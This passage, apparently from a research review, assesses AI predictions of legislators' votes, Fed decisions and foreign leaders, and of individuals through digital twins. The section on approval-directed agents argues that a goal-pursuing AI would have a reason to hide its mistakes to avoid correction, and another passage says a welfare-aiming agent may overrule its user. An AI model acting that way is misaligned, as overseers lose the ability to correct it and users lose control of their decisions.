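Kreutner and colleagues then varied what they told a smaller model about each member. Given only the name, the model scored 0.681, barely above the benchmark. Adding the national party raised this to 0.722, and adding everything else, including age, birthplace, country and European group, raised it only to 0.728. The model seems to have had little information about most of these politicians, since it mentioned the right European group at least once for only 150 of 653 members when given just their names. The experiment can't measure how much the name helped, because no version included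 the party without the name.

The arguments in the speeches mattered less than the persona. When the researchers rewrote the speeches to argue the opposite side, the larger model's score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753.

A member's own words are also a weaker guide to their vote than the party's position. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a member's speech from the debate and had them predict that member's vote. Half of the test votes were in favour and half against. Mistral Large got 75 percent right. Predicting that members would vote as their group usually had was right 65 percent of the time, and predicting that they would vote as their group did on that particular question was right 88 percent of the time. A forecaster would rarely know for certain how the group will vote, but parties often announce their positions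 in advance.

### Simulating the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has nineteen members when every seat is full, and twelve of them vote at any one time. Hawks tend to favour higher rates to control inflation, and doves tend to favour lower rates to support employment. Forecasters can predict the committee's decision without knowing its members well, because it usually depends on economic data and the members usually agree.

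*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had language models act out a Federal Reserve meeting in five stages. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) gave each simulated committee member a hawkish or dovish outlook and let the members revise their decisions over several rounds of debate. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.75 percent accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision would have been right 12 times. Three more correct predictions are a real but small advantage, and the training data of a model released by late 2025 may have included reports of the decisions it was predicting.

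Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, were more careful about timing. They built personas of 17 officials from speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts, using only material that was public before each meeting. The Fed releases transcripts after a five-year delay, and ignoring that delay would have raised the measured accuracy from 69 to 75 percent.

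Each persona answered 30 questions about monetary policy after reading the latest inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The researchers measured how close the answers were to typical hawkish and dovish statements and averaged the results across the committee. A simple classifier then used the average to predict whether the committee would raise, cut or hold interest rates. The table gives its accuracy on the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, along with that of several alternatives, including the Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting the interest rate from economic conditions.

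| Forecaster | Decisions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeating the previous decision | 78 |
| Personas of voting members | 72 |
| Personas of all members | 69 |
| Persona of the chair alone | 69 |
| Asking each persona how it would vote | 53 |
| Taylor rule | 53 |
| Always predicting no change | 47 |

The personas predicted the committee's decisions better than the Taylor rule did, but no better than assuming that each decision would repeat the previous one. They did correctly predict two of the seven meetings at which the committee changed course, all of which that assumption necessarily misses. They missed all six cuts. On meetings after the language model's training data ended, they did no better than always predicting no change.

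The chair's persona alone predicted the committee's decision as well as the personas of all the members together. Another program could identify which persona had written an answer 48 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance, but the differences between personas contributed almost nothing to the prediction.

### The larger backtest

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated a single meeting, in July 2025. A much larger version (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) tested 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026.

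Each simulated member has a biography, a record of policy leanings and summaries of recent speeches, with the newest counting most. The member reads economic data as they stood at the time, then recommends a rate and gives a confidence level c between 0 and 1. The simulation treats this recommendation as the centre of a bell curve of possible views, with a spread of

σ = 25 × (1 − c) ÷ c basis points

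A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the Fed usually moves rates by 25. A member who is 80 percent confident has a spread of about 6 basis points and changes position little after hearing a colleague's argument. One who is 50 percent confident has a spread of 25 basis points and changes position more. After two rounds of discussion, the chair proposes a rate and everyone votes.

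The simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change at 91 percent of meetings, compared with 66 percent for always predicting no change. Its average error was 8.3 basis points. When the Fed changed rates, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time. Kazinnik and Sinclair did not test it against a forecast that the Fed would repeat its last move, which would have been a fairer comparison because rises and cuts tend to come in long runs.

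When asked directly, the language model correctly stated the outcomes of 97 percent of the meetings. The researchers argue that the simulation did not rely on this memory, because nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could state. They also found that the average error was nearly the same before the training data ended in October 2023 (8.2 basis points) and after (9.1).

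At the 22 later meetings, the simulation had a larger average error than a rule that always predicted no change. The Fed moved rates six times at those meetings, by 175 basis points in all, so the rule's average error would have been 8.0 basis points. The simulation got the direction right at 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026, but so would a rule that always predicted a repeat of the previous decision. The simulation may still capture something about how the committee works, but its advantage over simple rules comes from the years that could have been covered in the model's training data.

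Dissent would be a better test of whether the simulation captures individuals. Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that the simulated rate would match the historical 4 to 8 percent, so the match is not evidence of accuracy. They backtested the interest rate but not who dissented. In projections for 2026, the text of their July draft lists two doves, Neel Kashkari and Christopher Waller, as the most frequent dissenters, while a table in the same draft shows only hawks dissenting. The predicted view of one person can also depend heavily on the version of the software. Kevin Warsh, the incoming chair, favours 3.38 percent in the draft's table and 3.64 percent in its text, which describes a later version of the simulation, and the difference is about the size of a normal rate cut.

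Discussion among the simulated members did not improve the forecasts. Combining their initial recommendations mechanically gave an average error of 7.5 basis points. Discussion did increase agreement, since removing parts of it raised dissent by about 40 percent.

The hardest benchmark would be the prices of federal funds futures, which investors use to bet on the Fed's next decision. Neither large backtest includes them. *FOMC In Silico* does give its simulated members two-year Treasury yields, which already reflect what investors expect the Fed to do. Beating the Taylor rule therefore doesn't show that the simulation can predict anything that investors can't.

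Kazinnik and Sinclair's first live forecasts, recorded on April 10, 2026, pointed to a rate cut later that month and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the software got both right, but only after the Fed had decided. Starting with the July 2026 meeting, the researchers have committed to publishing each forecast in advance, beside the odds on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. That should eventually allow a fair comparison, though the four meetings by the end of the year are too few to draw much of a conclusion.

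### Profiles and chatbots of foreign leaders

Intelligence agencies tried to predict the decisions of foreign leaders long before language models existed. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer profiled Adolf Hitler for the US wartime intelligence service and correctly judged suicide the most plausible way he would die. Before the Camp David peace talks of 1978, CIA analysts prepared profiles of Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin for President Carter. Langer's one success can't show how often profilers are right, and for a long time US intelligence agencies did not systematically score their own estimates.

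The CIA has a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The agency had developed it over the previous two years to help analysts who build profiles from public information and material collected by spies. Nover notes in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA, unusually, wanted the public to know about the tool.

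No public test shows how often these virtual leaders correctly predict what the real ones do. A chatbot can answer convincingly in a leader's style even if it can't predict the leader's next decision. Human raters found the simulated justices more realistic than the real ones, which is a reason not to judge such a tool by how it sounds. The CIA could compare the chatbot's sealed predictions with those of analysts who had the same files, and it may have done so in secret.

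### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining forecasts

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita instead treats a government's decision as the result of bargaining among people who want different things. Country experts list everyone with a stake in an issue and estimate what outcome each one wants, how much influence they have and how much they care. A computer then calculates who could outvote or pressure whom.

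Suppose a president, a ruling party and an army disagree about how much to concede in a peace deal, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Player | Preferred outcome | Influence | Interest | Weight (influence × interest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Ruling party | 60 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Army | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

The weights total 134. Added up from the low end of the scale, they pass the halfway mark of 67 at the party's position, so the first estimate is 60, even though the most influential player wants 20. The full model then simulates rounds of threats and compromises. It forecasts what a government will do, and the leader's own wishes are only one of its inputs.

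Supporters say the method is highly accurate. In a magazine profile on the Hoover Institution's website, the former CIA analyst Stanley Feder says that the agency tested it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. *The New Nostradamus* gives a total of more than 2,000 predictions and cites a separate study of 21 decisions in the European Community. An event page for Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* lists the Gulf War and the choice of Leonid Brezhnev's successor as Soviet leader among the method's successes.

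The 90 percent figure is hard to assess. The CIA has confirmed that it asked the questions but has kept the dates secret, so outsiders can't check each forecast against events. The figure also comes without a base rate. If most of the questions were about whether a government would keep its existing policy, an analyst who always predicted no change might have done nearly as well. And because experts supply the inputs, some of the accuracy is due to them.

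The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring the forecasts of political experts, was among the doubters. Bueno de Mesquita replied in *Judging Judgment* (2010), agreeing that peer-reviewed tests and comparisons are the best way to judge forecasting tools and arguing that his own record met that standard. His best public evidence comes from *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), in which he tested a new version of his model against several rivals on European Union data and it did better in most tests. This result supports using the method for negotiations among well-documented parties, but it is much weaker support for using it to predict a secretive ruler in a crisis.

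### Why leaders should be harder to predict

Nobody can yet measure how much less accurately AI predicts national leaders than legislators, because the studies use different scores and the leader chatbots have no public score. But there are good reasons to expect the difference to be large.

The simplest difference is the number of comparable decisions. The European Parliament study covered 27,770 individual votes from a single year. Helm and Dassori's covered 32 meetings, and the decision differed from the previous one at only seven of them. A leader who has ordered one invasion provides a single example, which isn't enough to separate the influence of the leader's character from that of the circumstances.

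Leaders also act on information that outsiders lack. Legislators explain themselves in debates and their parties tell them how to vote, but a president may be relying on a secret intelligence report or a private promise from an ally. The CIA has some of this information, so its chatbots could be more accurate than any a university could build, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking.

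Officials differ in whether they want others to predict them. Central bankers usually do, because surprises unsettle markets, and they give speeches partly to prepare investors for their decisions. A leader at war often gains from surprise. If a general can attack through either of two mountain passes and the enemy can defend only one, the general's safest plan is to choose at random. Even a perfect model of the general would then be right only half the time. But because a threat deters only people who believe it, the same leader may want to be completely predictable about retaliating for an attack on an ally.

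## Comparing ordinary people with AI models of them

Researchers cannot have a Supreme Court justice such as Samuel Alito vote on an invented case and then vote on it again two weeks later, but many ordinary people will answer invented questions twice for a modest fee. Researchers can also put the same new question to a person and to a digital twin of that person. To measure person-specific gain directly, they can change what they tell the twin while keeping everything else fixed, which the tests of Supreme Court forecasts did not do.

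The source of a model's predictions is also easier to identify for ordinary people than for famous ones. A language model's training text contains a great deal about Justice Alito, so leaving his record out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the model. That text probably contains nothing about a typical survey participant, so anything personal in the model's answers has to come from the researchers' material.

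### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues have revised their 2024 study of 1,052 Americans several times, and the November 2026 version has a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The interviewer first asked for the participant's life story, then asked about work, health, money, family and politics. It also added about 82 follow-up questions of its own per interview. Participants spoke roughly 6,500 words on average.

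The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

For each participant, the researchers made five twins by putting different material into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5. One prompt contained only the person's age, sex, race, party and ideology, and another contained a paragraph the person had written about themselves. The other three contained the interview, the survey answers, or both. The researchers withheld the answer being predicted, and for personality questions they withheld every question about the same trait.

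| Basis of the forecast | Social survey answers correct (%) | Average personality error (points, on a 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | 0.95 |
| The sample's typical answer | 59.3 | 0.65 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.65 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7 | 0.63 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.57 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.49 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.47 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.30 |

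The twins given both interview and survey material predicted answers to the social survey correctly 12.4 percentage points more often than the twins given demographics. In normalised accuracy, the interview and survey twins each scored 0.88, the combined twins 0.92 and the demographic twins 0.77. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reported 0.83 for the interview twins, 0.82 for the survey twins, 0.86 for the combined twins and 0.74 for the demographic twins.

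Most of the rise came from a better language model. When the researchers ran the twins on the older GPT-4o, accuracy was 56.2 percent with demographics and 68.3 percent with the combined material, a gain of 12.1 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was over four points more accurate with either kind of prompt. It was better at predicting how Americans of a given description would answer, but the gain from person-specific material hardly changed.

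The size of the gain also depends on how well the benchmark uses demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares language models with four predictors that don't use one, including a lookup of how people with the same demographics answered. This is sensible because a language model given someone's demographics may use them badly. In Park and colleagues' data, boosted trees trained on other participants' answers got 62.1 percent right from the same five demographic facts. The person-specific gain over the boosted trees is 10.7 points, which is still large.

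Some of the gain comes from answers that are already in the source material. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Survey twins benefited from closely related questions. In a test of 100 GPT-4o twins, removing the whole block of questions around the target, instead of only the target, cut accuracy from 64 to 60 percent.

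The interviews could have been shorter. Twins given a random fifth of the transcript were still 67.1 percent accurate. Twins given bullet points instead of the transcript were 68.7 percent accurate, so the facts and opinions participants gave mattered much more than how they expressed them.

For 200 participants, the researchers also asked the model for probabilities. They compared its Brier scores with those of a baseline that set each answer's probability to the share of the sample that chose it. The combined twins scored 28 percent better than this baseline, and the demographic twins only 3 percent better. Personal material therefore helped the model distinguish firm predictions from doubtful ones.

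The study has a large sample and a strong comparison, but outsiders can't fully check it because the interviews are private. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The questions took about two and a half hours and covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and well-known psychology experiments. Twins built from this dataset had done well in their first test. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), they matched people's answers 71.7 percent of the time, about 88 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But that test did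 not compare them with twins built from demographics alone.

For the mega-study, researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which they preregistered by publishing their plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a job where an algorithm screened applicants. 1,784 people took part. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 with all of the person's earlier answers.

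The full twins were hardly more accurate than the demographic twins, and the correlation between their answers and the real people's was a weak 0.20. Even a model with no information about the person scored 0.734 for accuracy, against 0.748 for the full twins, though its correlation was only 0.08. (That correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to those differences.)

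Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation they got was 0.23. The personal data may have been the main limitation, since people's earlier answers apparently contained little that any method could use to predict new ones. When they trained boosted trees on everyone's 500 earlier answers and up to 650 other people's answers to the new question, the correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins matched trees trained on about 180 people, which is impressive for a model that had seen no answers to the new question.

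The new questions also helped to expose leakage. People tend to stick with whatever option is set as the default. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training text described the classic result.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues grouped the twins' errors into five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differed too little from one another. The twins' answers were less spread out than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was closer to that of a model with no personal information (17.5 percent of the scale away) than to the real person's (25.2 percent away).

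The full twins were even closer to the demographic twins, differing by 13.2 percent of the scale. The researchers interpret this closeness as stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable, because two answers from one model share its tendencies and lack the variation that makes people contradict themselves from one week to the next.

Park and colleagues ran similar checks on their own twins. Twins built from both interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time, with the demographic twin 69 percent and with a model given no personal information 64 percent. Twins built from only one of the two sources still leaned slightly towards the demographic answer. Stereotyping therefore isn't inevitable, but overcoming it took a lot of relevant personal material.

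The twins were more accurate for some groups than for others, a pattern called representation bias. In the mega-study, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. In the interview study, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 points for demographic twins and 2.7 points for combined twins. Even a perfect method might show a gap, because the groups that were hardest to predict also changed their own answers most over two weeks.

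The mega-study also found ideological biases that were not simply partisan. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted. Their answers were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used such twins to gauge customers' views of its algorithms would get misleadingly favourable results.

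The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning the twins knew too much and made too few mistakes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives examples from other models. When people guess how many countries Africa has, an arbitrary number they have just seen usually sways them. Twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse it, preferring the risk of doing nothing to the risk of acting. Across five models, 0.2 to 9.4 percent of twins refused.

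### Correlation within one person and across people

The two research groups also calculated correlations differently. For their main figures on personality and the economic games, Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with their twin's across several questions, then averaged over people. The mega-study correlated people's answers to each question with their twins' across everyone who answered it, then averaged over questions. The same predictions can score very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

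In this invented example, three people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the person's answer followed by the prediction.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Carla | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How acceptable is cheating on taxes? | 1, predicted 2 | 2, predicted 3 | 3, predicted 2 | 0 |
| How far do you trust newspapers? | 6, predicted 5 | 5, predicted 6 | 4, predicted 5 | 0 |
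| How important is your family? | 9, predicted 8 | 7, predicted 8 | 8, predicted 9 | 0 |
| Correlation within the person | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | |

Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy by the mega-study's formula is 0.90. The correlations within each person are almost perfect because the model correctly predicts that everyone values family more than tax cheating. Yet the predictions are useless for identifying who trusts newspapers most. Predicting 2, 5 and 8 for all three people would be slightly more accurate, at 0.93, without using any information about them.

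An answer can be split into a part shared by everyone and a part belonging to the person:

answer = average for the question + personal difference

When the average answer varies a lot between questions, it largely determines the correlation across one person's answers. Among different people's answers to the same question, the average is the same for everyone, so only personal differences affect the correlation. Court forecasts have the same ambiguity. A model could correctly rank cases by how likely Alito is to vote to reverse, just by recognising weak lower-court rulings, and still be unable to predict which justices will join him.

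*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that models predict people's average answers well, with a correlation of 0.77 across 133 questions in the mega-study's data. Zhang and Ma likewise found higher correlations within people than across them for every kind of personal information they gave their twins. On Twin-2K-500, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

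The latest version of the interview study reports correlations both within a person and across people. For personality, the interview twins' correlation was 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For the economic games, it was 0.48 within a person and 0.11 across people. In the games, the demographic twins did better than the interview twins within a person, at 0.56, but worse across people, at 0.04.

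The difference in measures explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies, but not all of it. On social survey questions with ordered answers, the combined twins' correlation across people was 0.64, more than three times the mega-study's 0.20. (The statistic behind the 0.64 estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes and tends to run higher than an ordinary correlation, but that can't account for so large a gap.)

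The remaining difference probably comes from how closely the new questions resembled the material about the person. Someone's views on welfare are a good guide to their views on taxes, but a personality test is little help in predicting whether they would share a particular news article. This would explain why accuracy fell when Park and colleagues removed neighbouring survey questions, and why the boosted trees did poorly on the mega-study's questions. The explanation is moderately encouraging for forecasts of judges, whose past votes resemble their future ones much more closely than the 500 answers resembled the new studies.

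### Choosing what to tell the twin

Interviews and specially designed surveys are expensive, so Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used existing data in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built AI twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years and recorded more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone. They tested three open-weight models on 183 questions they had held back.

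The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, which, as in the mega-study, includes credit for near misses. The best correlation across people was 0.59. The new questions again came from the same survey as the personal material. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one fact often implies another, so these scores may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the survey's questions by normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread over the options:

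entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ ÷ log K

Here pₖ is the share of people choosing option k, and K is the number of options. A yes-or-no question that divides people equally scores 1, while one that 95 percent answer the same way scores 0.29, so its answers give little information about most of them. The twins improved as the researchers added questions in ranked order, but the gains kept shrinking after the first three quarters of the questions.

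A question that divides people may still be unrelated to the one a forecaster wants to answer. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, looked for the past answers that mattered to a specific task. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had seen 40 products with prices, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43, and said whether they would buy each one.

A language model read the purchase questions and proposed six traits that might affect the choices. For each trait, it collected relevant answers from a person's survey history. The researchers kept a trait only if adding those answers improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. They kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which together drew on just seven survey questions. The system also learned when to use each trait. For example, it considered a dislike of commonplace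 brands only when the product was clearly mainstream or clearly distinctive.

Deng and colleagues then tested the method on 30 other people and 20 other products. A small model predicted 57.3 percent of the answers correctly with the full survey history, and 62.3 percent with the two traits and the rules for using them. The same predictions matched 55.8 and 62.6 percent, respectively, of the answers participants gave in a later session. Larger models with the full history did not do significantly better than the small model with the two traits.

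The participants agreed with their own earlier answers 85 percent of the time, so even the improved twins fell well short. With only 30 people in the test, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But the result suggests that hundreds of irrelevant answers can hide the few that matter, which is why Stiglitz extracted features from court documents instead of giving his model the full text.

Zhang and Ma found something similar for personality. Digital twins given only the most relevant information did almost as well as those given everything. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) takes a more general approach, sorting each person's past answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences.

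Indiscriminately shortening the information given to a model about a person has had mixed results. Peng and colleagues cut their prompts to about a tenth of the original length with little effect, but Kinzinger and Hartmann's AI models of people were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary of the person.

### When a low average error is misleading

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a person's Facebook posts to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The researchers compared these predictions with the answers the same models gave without any posts and with guesses based on how people in general score. Neither the posts nor longer extracts from them consistently improved the predictions.

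The average error concealed a weakness in predicting people with unusual scores. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so a model that predicts scores near the middle will usually be close. Suppose nine people score 3 out of 5 for extraversion and one scores 5. Predicting 3 for everyone gives an average error of 0.2 points, but the prediction for the person who scores 5 is off by 2 points.

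Di Cursi and colleagues measured the models' accuracy separately for people with low, middling and high trait scores. At the extremes, the models either made predictions too close to the middle or did well at one end and badly at the other. For example, a model that always predicts high extraversion will do well on extraverts and fail on introverts. The researchers also gave the models a person's actual trait scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. GPT-4 did this best, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, which suggests that inferring personality from the posts was a large part of the difficulty.

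GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral are mostly old models, and newer ones might extract more from the same posts. Facebook posts may also contain less information about a person than a two-hour interview about their life. Park and colleagues' interviews reduced the average personality error from 0.65 to 0.57, but almost nine tenths of the error remained. The test of extremes is useful with any model, because a personal model should improve most on a general one when the person is unusual.

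### Choices with money at stake

Nearly all this evidence concerns what people say. The General Social Survey and the personality tests record stated attitudes, habits and circumstances. The mega-study mostly measured opinions, ratings and intentions, such as how likely someone was to apply for a job. Participants in Deng and colleagues' test did not have to buy the juice. People may choose differently when a choice has real consequences, so a twin could predict their answers well but fail to predict what they do.

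The five games in the interview study are the main exception. Two of them covered the two roles in a trust game, where one player decides how much money to send to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In the public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. In the other two games, participants chose whether to share money with a stranger and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They could earn a bonus of up to $10 in each session, depending on their choices.

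Personal material did not reduce the error in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for combined twins, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice every time. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins also made less trusting and less generous choices than the participants. In the trust game, combined twins sent 52 percent of their money, while participants sent 68 percent. Combined twins contributed 56 percent to the shared pot, compared with 74 percent for participants.

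Training an open-weight model on other participants' data cut the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. The lower error is therefore not evidence that the model was better at telling individuals apart.

The interviews still provided a little information about individuals, raising the correlation across people from 0.04 with demographics to 0.11. The participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of only 0.44, so some of the difficulty came from their inconsistency. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake, and propose adding records of what people have done. A twin that bargains or spends on someone's behalf would need to predict choices with such stakes.

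The games are weak evidence about how well AI can predict the votes of judges and legislators. Those votes have consequences, and forecasters have long records of them, whereas the stakes in the games were at most $10 and the twins had no record of how the participants had played before.

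## Using a model of a person to act on that person's behalf

People delegate decisions because they don't want to make every one themselves, so their instructions leave gaps. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under $200 a night, and the only room left at that price is an hour from the centre. Booking it would follow the instruction, but the traveller would probably refuse it. An agent that can predict what its principal (the person or body it acts for) would choose can fill the gap without asking.

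The problem is more serious in medicine. People can write an advance directive, which sets out the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Most never do, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Someone else then has to work out what the patient would have wanted.

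A prediction can be useful in these cases without being very accurate, as long as it serves the person better than following their instructions literally, using a default that suits the average customer, or constantly asking them questions.

### Four targets

"What the person would want" can mean several things. Suppose an employee who has just missed a promotion tells her agent to send a furious resignation letter.

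| Target | Possible answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What she would choose now | Send the letter | Watch what she does |
| What she would choose on reflection | Wait, then ask her manager for an explanation | Give her time and information, then ask |
| What she would approve of afterwards | Sending it, if she soon finds a better job | Ask her later, though only about what the agent actually did |
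| What is good for her | Leave, but find another job first | No agreed test |

Tests on votes and survey answers measure only how well a model predicts what people choose at the time. Predicting what they would choose after reflection is harder, partly because the answer depends on the kind of reflection. The employee might calm down after thinking for an evening, but a year of thought might change what she wants from work.

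Later approval is easy to observe, but the agent's own action can affect it. She may be glad the agent sent the letter if it leads to a better job, or glad the agent held it back if she is promoted in the spring. Since she could end up approving of either action, the agent can't choose between them on approval alone. An agent that aims at her welfare needs a view of what makes a life go well, and may end up overruling her.

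Medical ethics already separates two of these targets. Relatives using "substituted judgement" try to decide as the patient would have, while those using "best interests" choose what would most benefit the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictive model can help only with the factual question.

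### Approval-directed agents

About a decade ago, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents that take whichever action their human operator would, on reflection, consider best. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he gives the example of an agent called Arthur, which estimates how highly a man called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh had a few hours to think about it. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

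Christiano contrasted this with an agent that pursues a goal, such as making Hugh rich. If its designers describe the goal badly, a capable agent has a reason to hide the mistake, because a correction would stop it from reaching the goal it was given. Arthur has no such reason as long as Hugh would disapprove of hiding mistakes. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and Hugh can notice and fix the problem. But Hugh's judgement also limits how well Arthur acts. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that look good to Hugh, even if it could find better ones.

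Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and the alternative is a slow detour. If Hugh would give a 1 to whichever option turns out best and a 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the detour has an expected rating of 0.999 and crossing 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. An agent that can predict only which option a person would pick therefore lacks important information about how bad the other options would be.

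### Learning one user's preferences

Chatbot developers usually learn what people want from comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of replies people pick, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. A personalised reward model scores replies differently for each user. If r_u(a) is the score of reply a for user u, the probability that this user prefers a to b is

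P(u prefers a to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_u(a) − r_u(b))))

The probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent and a two-point lead gives 88 percent.

A shared reward model scores replies the same way for everyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the drawback with one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. If each user's own scores put their favourite two points ahead, a personalised model predicts an 88 percent chance that they choose it, while a shared model can at best score the replies equally and predict 50 percent for both users.

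Real users may differ much less than this. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's score into two parts:

r_u(a) = score shared by all users + personal adjustment for user u

They fitted both parts to users' past choices, then checked how much accuracy fell when they removed the personal adjustments. One of their datasets covered 200 people from Community Alignment, a survey of chatbot preferences in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64 percent of these users' held-out choices, and the new model predicted 67 percent. Removing the personal adjustments changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning what these users had in common.

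The adjustments didn't improve accuracy even for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with only five, they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the model was fitting noise. They also didn't improve accuracy on PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations with people from 75 countries.

A result like this could mean that the method can't detect personal preferences at all, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial users with known tastes. Each user's own scores predicted 91 percent of that user's choices, while a single set of scores shared by all users predicted 52 percent. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method can find strong preferences, but it could still miss preferences that are weak or that the underlying language model represents in some other way.

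Eldagla and colleagues also tested LoRe, an earlier method of personalisation. It was right on 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of new ones, three points below the off-the-shelf model. LoRe's published scores were higher, but its creators told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in data preparation had affected those scores.

Other recent tests look better for personalisation. In *PersRM-R1* (2025), a reward model that had seen an example of a person's text reached 93.8 percent accuracy on one test set, compared with 67.8 percent for a generic reward model. But the developers had trained the personalised model for this task, so the 26-point gap reflects both the training and the example. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model scored below 76 percent, and models without any user profile still did better than chance, so some of the score doesn't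 depend on knowing about the individual.

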